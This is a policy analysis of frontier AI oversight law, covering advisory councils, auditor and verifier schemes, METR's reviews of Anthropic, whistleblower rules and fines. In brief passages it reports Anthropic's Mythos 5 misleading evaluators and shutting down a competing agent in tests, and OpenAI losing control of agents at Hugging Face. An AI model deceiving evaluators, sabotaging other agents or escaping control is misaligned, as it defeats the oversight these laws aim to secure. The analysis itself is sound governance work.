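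**Conflicts of interest.** Applicants must declare any private, charitable or political interest that might matter, and officials search their public statements and social media. Managing conflicts will be harder for AI because few people know the subject well and they change jobs often. For example, by the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer worked for California's Office of Emergency Services. A law could bar people with a current financial interest in a developer, publish everyone's declarations, and make members wait a year before joining a company they had advised on. A ban on anyone who had ever worked at a frontier laboratory would exclude many people who know how these companies operate.

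Committee members work about two days a month at £800 a day, or £19,200 a year. That is too little time to check a national climate programme, so they rely on a secretariat of around 60 people. The committee hires its own staff, but the governments must approve its chief executive. The schedule guarantees no minimum budget, so ministers who disliked the committee's advice could cut its funding without changing the law. A council for frontier AI could receive a fixed percentage, set in statute, of the developer fees that fund the regulator.

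**Confidential information.** The Climate Change Committee can do much of its work from public data, and its members need only a basic security check. An AI council restricted to public documents would know little more than a well-informed journalist. SB 53 limits access to summaries of internal-use risks to personnel with a "specific need to know". It lets officials share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, among others, but an independent council might not count as such an agency. A statute has to name the council as a recipient of both the summaries and the reports, and penalise members who leak them.

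The committee must publish the minutes of its meetings but can withhold anything it could refuse to release under freedom of information law. An AI council would need a similar exception for information about weapons and unfixed software flaws. It could still publish its conclusion, for example that a certain kind of safeguard is failing, and give the evidence to officials privately.

The schedule also makes the committee's acts valid even if seats are empty or a member was improperly appointed. Without such a clause, a government could stop the committee from criticising it by leaving a seat empty, and anyone who disliked the committee's advice could challenge it on a technicality.

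### A duty to reply

Section 36 of the act requires the committee to report to Parliament every year on the country's progress towards its carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five years. The committee must also give its view on whether the country is likely to meet them. The usual deadline is 30 June. Section 37 requires the Secretary of State to respond by 15 October to the points the committee raised. Both documents go to Parliament, so a minister cannot withhold an unwelcome report.

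But section 37 also lets the minister extend the deadline by order, and ministers have done so repeatedly. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) came out on 30 March 2023, 166 days after the usual date. Later that year, the order *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved the next deadline to 31 October. NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024) records an extension to 19 December 2024. A letter by Miliband (2024), in *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, shows that the government responded two days before that deadline. The government had a reasonable excuse for the delay because it had won an election in July.

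In 2025 the government extended the deadline again. The page for the UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025) records that a parliamentary committee that checks such orders for technical defects drew this one to both houses' special attention. It did so on 22 October, after the original deadline had passed. The procedure in Parliament ended on 5 November, a week after the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) appeared, so objecting to the delay by then would have had little effect.

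Northern Ireland's climate law has a simpler rule. The explanatory note on *Section 47* describes a duty to respond within six months of receiving a report. That is longer than the three and a half months between the usual British dates for report and response, and because the period starts when the report arrives, a late report does not shorten it.

A government response can arrive on time and still be inadequate. The Institution of Civil Engineers, in *Is UK government doing enough get net zero back on track*, found more ambition in the December 2024 response but not enough detail on how the government would deal with the committee's main concerns. The committee can also publish a reply to the government's response. In *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019), the Committee on Climate Change complained that ministers were still relying on more research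 and guidance, instead of action, to prepare for a warmer climate. The act does not require these replies, but they let readers see quickly which points a minister has avoided.

### Does anyone follow the advice?

The committee has most influence over the levels of emissions targets and carbon budgets. Under the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008), a minister must "obtain, and take into account" its advice before changing the 2050 target. A minister who sets a carbon budget at a level the committee didn't recommend must publish the reasons. This is sometimes called "comply or explain", and governments have generally chosen to comply. In 2026 the government accepted the committee's advice to cut emissions by about 87% from 1990 levels in the period 2038 to 2042, and Parliament approved the budget, as Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval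 from Parliament* (2026) reported. In the debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Climate Change*, the minister defending the budget pointed out that it followed the committee's advice.

The government follows advice on how to reach the targets less often, because a plan for next year is harder for current ministers to commit to than a target for 2040. In its reply to *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), a report by MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee, the government accepted the recommended level but rejected or put off several requests for detailed plans. Those requests came from MPs, not from the Climate Change Committee, but the pattern resembles the engineers' complaint.

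*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) found that British parliamentarians from different parties relied on the Climate Change Committee's work as a trusted source of information in the act's first decade. The committee also says that all four of the UK's legislatures frequently cite its recommendations. Citation is a modest kind of influence, and it is hard to tell how much a government that cites the advice would have done without it. The committee may also recommend only what it expects ministers to accept.

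The climate committee advises on a single quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas, which officials already measure. An AI council would probably have a harder time at first, because advice that a developer's tests are inadequate would be easier to dispute.

### The Friends of the Earth cases

Courts have twice enforced the British government's duties to plan and report. Section 13 of the Climate Change Act requires the minister to prepare policies that he or she considers will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets. Section 14 requires the minister to set out those policies in a report to Parliament. In October 2021 the government published its Net Zero Strategy to meet the section 14 duty. Three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, challenged the strategy in the High Court.

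The evidence showed that officials had added up the effects of the policies they could quantify and found that these would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. The minister's briefing did not break that total down by policy, so he could not judge which policies the plan depended on, or how the unquantified ones would make up the missing 5%. The report to Parliament did not mention the shortfall. In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the minister had not had enough information to approve the strategy lawfully, and that the report lacked the information Parliament and the public needed to assess the strategy. He ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

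The government published its replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, a day before the deadline. The three groups sued again. In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon held that the second plan was also unlawful, mainly because of section 13. The minister had assumed that every policy would deliver its full emissions savings, without enough information from his officials about the risk that individual policies would fall short. The judge gave the government a year to produce a new plan.

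The government needed longer, and Holder reported in *High Court gives government until Autumn to produce new UK climate plan* that the court allowed an extra six months. SmartestEnergy's *Government granted extension for climate action plan* (2025) gave the new deadline as the end of October. Parliament had waited four years for a lawful account of a policy that began in 2021 when the government published the third plan on 29 October 2025, the same day as the late reply to the committee.

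Both judges enforced duties about information, much as the court in *Bracking* had when officials' papers hid the effect of closing a fund. Neither decided whether the policies were good enough or ordered the government to cut emissions. But the groups won more than a corrected document, because ministers had to consider how likely each policy was to work before telling Parliament that the whole plan would work.

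The claimants could win because the act required the report to set out policies for meeting a numerical budget. Judges could measure the report against that budget, so a missing 5% mattered. SB 53's annual incident report has no comparable purpose. A judge could tell if the Office of Emergency Services had failed to produce one, but would struggle to rule that a one-page report was too short. If the statute required the office to explain whether developers' safeguards were keeping up with their models' abilities, and on what evidence, a court could at least check whether officials had considered the question.

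### Advisory bodies for AI

Several governments have created or considered AI bodies by statute. None combines the Climate Change Committee's independence with its right to a reply.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it does | Must government respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Advises the AI Office and can issue alerts about models | No, but an alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate |
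| EU advisory forum | The Commission, from industry, civil society and academia | Gives opinions and publishes an annual report | No |
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | The governor, lieutenant governor and speaker | Reports to the legislature and trains officials | No |
| South Korea's national AI committee | The president, who chairs it | Decides on the national AI plan | It is part of the government |
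| US National AI Advisory Committee | The Secretary of Commerce | Advises the president and reports to Congress | No |
| UK's proposed AI Authority | Left to ministers' regulations | Would monitor risks and look for gaps in regulation | No |

The EU's scientific panel has the strongest power, which is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel's experts must be independent of AI providers.

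The AI Act is weak here because it allows the Commission to investigate after an alert but does not require it to. The alert would still create a record, so if a model later caused a disaster, officials would have to explain why they had not acted on a written warning from their own experts. Californians who know of an incident can only report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which may leave the report unread.

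The EU also has an advisory forum of companies, start-ups, civil society groups and academics, along with permanent members such as the EU's cybersecurity agency and its standards bodies. The forum can tell the Commission what a rule will cost or whom it will hurt. Because its members represent interests, it is poorly suited to judging whether a particular model is dangerous. A drafter who wants both kinds of advice should probably copy the EU and create two bodies.

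Texas created its council in a 2025 act that mostly concerns harmful uses of AI, not frontier models. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and speaker appoint two each, so no official appoints a majority. The act forbids the council to issue binding rules or guidance, and its reports to the legislature are optional, so it could publish very little and still comply with the law.

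South Korea took the opposite approach by putting its president in charge of its AI committee. The AI Basic Act as passed allowed the committee up to 45 members, with a majority from outside government. A committee chaired by the president can get ministries to act, which an outside council can't be sure of doing, but it is unlikely to publish a report saying that the president's AI policy has failed.

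Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a statute that took effect on 1 January 2021, and required a first report within a year. The Commerce Department did not announce the members until April 2022, after the deadline had passed, and the committee published its report in May 2023.

Britain's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes introduced in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025, would have required ministers to create an AI Authority. The authority would have monitored risks across the economy and checked whether existing regulators covered AI properly. The bill left the authority's design to later regulations, so ministers would have decided how independent it was.

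China amended its Cybersecurity Law to put a monitoring duty on the state itself. Under the new article, in force since 1 January 2026, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article names no agency, sets no deadline and requires no report. It may help officials justify more detailed rules or a budget request, but nobody could identify a date on which the state had broken it. Most of the article is about promoting AI, so officials could cite it in favour of either growth or caution.

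### Drafting against delay and neglect

The failures in these examples are fairly predictable. Reports come late, advisory seats stay empty, ministers answer only the easy points, and nobody has a clear right to go to court about it.

Vacancies are the easiest problem to overlook. The Climate Change Committee had no permanent chair from June 2023 until July 2025. An interim chair kept it running, and the clause on vacancies kept its work valid, but that clause also meant ministers had no urgent need to appoint a permanent chair. The law can guard against long vacancies by letting members stay until their successors arrive, and by letting someone else make the appointment when the usual authority takes too long.

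Legislators need to define the right to sue more carefully in the United States than in Britain, where campaign groups can usually show enough interest in a public decision to challenge it. New York and Illinois state that their acts create no private right to sue over violations. This may not prevent every case against an agency, because state courts have long had a separate power to order officials to perform a clear legal duty, such as publishing a report by a fixed date. Whether a campaign group could ask a court to use that power would depend on each state's rules on who may bring a case. A legislature can settle the question by specifying in the act who may sue.

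Here is one way to write these answers into a frontier law. The periods are only illustrations.

> (1) On or before 1 March each year, the Office shall publish a report stating, with its evidence, how many incident reports it received, how many it reviewed, and whether developers' safeguards are keeping pace with their models' abilities. (2) The Council shall publish its advice on that report within 60 days. Within a further 90 days, the Governor shall publish a reply that accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives reasons. (3) The Governor may extend the reply deadline once, by up to 30 days, by publishing the reasons before it passes. (4) If the appointing authority leaves a seat on the Council empty for 90 days, the remaining members shall fill it. (5) Any resident may ask a court to order the Office or the Governor to publish an overdue document or to add missing content that this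 section requires.

Under the third paragraph, the British government's reply of December 2024 would have been 33 days late. Whether an on-time reply would have been better depends on what a new government would have written in the time allowed. A strict deadline can lead to a superficial reply, although the duty to answer each recommendation limits that risk.

The fourth paragraph suits a council that only gives advice. If the council could also block a model or fine a company, letting it choose its own members would raise questions about who controlled it, and possibly about whether the arrangement was constitutional.

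Officials would resist the last paragraph most. A government that expects to be sued over every omission may write longer reports instead of better ones, as American agencies did with environmental statements before the Supreme Court told judges to defer to the agencies. Limiting the court to content listed in the statute reduces that risk, but then no court can make the Office disclose something the drafter forgot to list, such as the number of unread incident reports.

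## Checking what developers report

Officials who enforce a frontier AI law rely mainly on what the developer tells them. The company writes its own safety framework, runs the tests, decides which events count as incidents and chooses what goes into its summaries. The state laws ban materially false statements, but an official reading a short summary can seldom tell whether it is false. Honest mistakes are just as hard to spot. For example, the OpenAI staff who saw their agents' message board in June 2026 and let the test continue would probably have shown as little concern in a report to the state.

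Legislators can have outsiders check what developers report, or protect employees who speak up. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) contrasts the Illinois law with those of California and New York, which only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

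### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An outside checker can answer three different questions about a developer:

- Compliance: did it follow its safety framework?
- Adequacy: would the framework control the risks if the developer followed it?
- Safety: is the risk from this particular model acceptable?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two employees will spend an afternoon looking for biological dangers before each release. They do so and find nothing. The developer has complied, but the framework is plainly inadequate and nobody knows whether the model is safe. An auditor hired to check only compliance would report no violations, and many readers would take that to mean the model is safe.

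Compliance is easier to check than adequacy or safety, because the auditor compares what the developer promised with records of what it did. To judge whether the developer's practices are adequate, an auditor needs a view of what good safety practice looks like, and the field has not agreed on one. Anyone judging whether a system is safe must also find a way to measure safety, and the difficulty of doing so led legislators to require effort instead of results.

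| Law | Compliance | Adequacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | No required outside check | No required outside check | No required outside check |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | No required outside check | No required outside check |
| California's SB 813 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Yearly audit of large developers | Licensed verifier for very large developers | The same verifier |

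### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with section 10 of the act. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The framework duty starts on the same day, so the first auditors may have little conduct to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first public report may not appear until 2029.

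Section 10 covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state. This omission is odd because officials are unlikely to discover an unreported incident on their own. The auditor would still see some of how the developer handles incidents, since the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

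Illinois does not license these auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A shareholding would clearly count as a financial interest, but it is less clear whether an accounting firm has one if it earns $20 million a year from the developer for other work.

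The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking or copying. Those restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor with no notes would struggle to defend its findings a year later. The act mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, so a developer might also refuse interviews.

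The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts;
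- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

A developer that missed one test deadline out of 200 may have substantially complied, though the Attorney General could still seek a fine for missing that deadline. Skipping the audit is a separate violation. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General can use it to decide what to investigate.

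Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. No clause clearly entitles officials to an unredacted copy, though the drafters evidently expected them to hold some, because another clause exempts any they hold from public records law.

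Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The shift is modest for now, because an Illinois auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, even if those promises were minimal.

### California's two laws about auditors

California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, but the state still does not require any developer to hire one.

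SB 813 creates an official status for qualified auditors, called independent verification organizations. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing organizations, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organizations must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

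An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (July 2026), would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the final version a "landmark law" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but that description is generous because the law doesn't require developers to do anything.

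SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a favorable audit as evidence that it was careful. But the victims could use an unfavorable one against the developer, so the companies that most need an audit have a reason not to commission one.

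The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Applicants submit their qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of the standards they use, but they do not take an examination. The state publishes these submissions with a warning that registration is not an endorsement.

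Independence rules bar registered auditors from auditing systems they helped design or run, and from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a job with a material role in what they are auditing. Their reports must also disclose the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any material evidence they could not get. This California rule is better than Illinois's, which requires auditors to describe what they reviewed but not what they could not see. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

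Amendments considerably weakened the rule on auditors working for companies they audit. The 2025 version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

The two states' schedules are also poorly aligned. Illinois law requires developers to start hiring auditors a year before California has to open its register. The register probably won't cover those audits, because the California law seems to concern only compliance with California's own statutes.

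### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding scheme is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would replace many state rules on the same subjects. A company would take on more duties as its revenue and AI spending grow (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

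| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report at each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, summarise internal-use risks every three months, register, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

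The bill's list of incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report losing control of its agents at Hugging Face, if the model was large enough for the bill to cover. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would be another violation.

The yearly audit matches Illinois's almost word for word, except that it covers only compliance with the framework and gives auditors access to staff and systems. The larger change is the verifier, which would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to weigh a product's usefulness against a small chance of mass death, and two competent experts could easily reach opposite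 answers.

The process has four steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier which corrections it has made or plans to make.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

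If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to submit another report. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

But the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections. The developer could reply that it planned to do very little, the verifier could call that inadequate, and both would have met their deadlines. The Under Secretary could then tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, which would take time, or ask the Secretary of Commerce for an emergency order.

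An emergency order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Taken literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but a drafter who wants the stricter reading should state it in the text.

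Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, so a decision on 10 April would leave the Secretary at most five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. California's expert panel proposed a similar power but would let a company ask a court to suspend an order.

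Disobeying would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison. In return, companies would get some predictability, because the government could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. If that risk was the Commerce Department's reason for using export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the bill would have barred it from doing so.

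### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, already does voluntary reviews that resemble a verifier's work. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after the company gave it an unredacted version and other materials (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a model automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026).

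The most useful example is METR's review of Anthropic's claim that the misalignment risk was low. METR published it on 20 October as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators and shut down a competing agent.

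METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The conclusion therefore gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the company does nothing wrong.

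METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi summed up that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

A compliance auditor could have missed all of this, since Anthropic might have followed every procedure in its framework and still made a weak argument. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would instead have had to decide whether the mitigation was acceptable, even though the best available answer was that the danger was probably low for reasons largely unrelated to mitigation.

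The review was also slow compared with the release of new models, though quick for an audit. Anthropic's report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR's verdict came 14 weeks later.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Under SB 315, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer normally chooses and pays its own checker. Both state laws forbid fees that depend on the result, and the federal bill forbids them for its yearly audits. But these rules don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor the next year because it disliked the report. If a developer pays $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for ten years, a harsh report puts $30 million at risk.

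Some of the best evidence that independent auditing matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limits, and the plants then cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI, because repeating an assessment of a frontier model is far harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney.

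Legislators have mostly chosen to register or license auditors rather than assign them to developers. California's panel also recommended licensed evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its proposed methods were adequate. Licensing keeps out the worst applicants, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor that qualifies.

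The FRONTIER Act has something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary could require a licensed verifier to submit an extra report to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the bill does not require this to be the verifier the developer hired. A legislature that wanted auditors to be more independent could pay them from fees on all developers, assign them by lot, and reassign them every few years.

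To encourage care, the bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to have acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to attract applicants, because few insurers would cover a small research group against a billion-dollar disaster. But under this rule, a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

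The shortage of expertise limits all these schemes. As with an advisory council, a strict ban on past ties to developers would exclude many qualified people. METR's most thorough investigation of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks. If six very large developers each needed two assessments of that length a year, the country would need about 132 team-weeks of work, or three full-time teams. That is achievable, but random assignment only works well with more teams.

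The FRONTIER Act accounts for the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take clients. The duty never starts if no verifier qualifies. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

### Cost and secrecy

Developers object that audits cost too much and expose their secrets. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised concerns about cost in a letter about the bill and added that the auditing industry was still developing. The state also pays, and the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register, roughly what New York budgeted for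 its new AI office.

The objection about cost is fairly weak for a frontier law. A $5 million audit would be a real burden for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, taking 1% of its revenue, but the leading developers earn many times that threshold. Waiting for an auditor before each release could cost them more than the fee, though no audit in SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act requires them to wait.

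Protecting trade secrets is a harder problem, because an auditor who learns how a company trains its models could pass that on to a rival, deliberately or by changing jobs. In response to concerns from Anthropic and others, Illinois legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. The resulting rules let a developer control where auditors read its documents and what they take away.

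Redaction can defeat the purpose of an audit, though. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR warned that the public would therefore have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal, according to a German version of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

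METR kept the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement tells readers how far to trust the public version, and a legislature could require every auditor to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. SB 315 requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions but does not require the auditor to say whether they mattered.

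The FRONTIER Act would also entitle the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to a verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials, neither of which the public would see. If an official thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions.

### Employees as a check

Auditors only visit a company, so an employee may be the first person outside management to learn that it has skipped a test. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot use a contract to stop them from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, or punish them for doing so.

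The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Protecting reports of danger matters because a developer can comply with SB 53 and still be about to cause a disaster. Most other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a lawful but dangerous practice would have much weaker protection.

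Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The person who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the message board through such a channel before the Hugging Face break-in. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, since a report about one unreleased model's biological tests might have only three or four possible sources.

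The burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General in March that her company skipped a test, and the company fires her in April. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can bring these cases themselves, ask for an injunction and recover their lawyers' fees.

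Illinois copied the internal channel and the ban on retaliation, and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. But it left out California's rule on the burden of proof and barred private lawsuits over violations of the act, so an employee who lost her job would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, because they are not employees. SB 53 would not stop a developer from ending their contracts the day after they contacted the Attorney General. Nor does it protect the staff of outside auditors. AB 1405 protects them when they report their own firm's misconduct, but not when they report a danger they found at the developer.

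SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but it does not state whether former employees can rely on that rule. It also does not protect anyone for speaking to the public or the press. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, as Zvi recounted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If he had said this in an interview while still at the company, SB 53 would not have protected his job. A legislature could extend the protection to contractors, auditors' staff and former employees by adding them to the definition of a covered employee. A protection for disclosures to the press is harder to draft, because a warning about a dangerous model can contain the details someone would need to misuse it.

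## Penalties, lawsuits and constitutional limits

Employees and auditors can reveal a breach, but a developer may still break the law if that is cheaper than obeying it. The three American frontier laws have low maximum fines, and there are no publicly known fines under SB 53, the only one of the three in force. The biggest case against a frontier developer so far relies on much older laws. A company has asked the courts to block one of California's AI disclosure laws, and some members of Congress want a federal law to replace the state ones.

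### What a breach costs

| | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | For a company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million (0.015%) |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $600 million, or 3% |

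A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and $600 million in 11 days. Suppose skipping a test promised in its framework would let it release a model a week early and earn an extra $10 million. In California, it would still gain $9 million even if the Attorney General were certain to win the maximum fine. Under the EU's maximum fine, skipping the test would lose money on average unless the chance of that fine was below 1 in 60.

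Fines would usually be below the maximum because all these laws scale the penalty to the seriousness of the breach. The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but the state laws do not require this for a missing document. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it.

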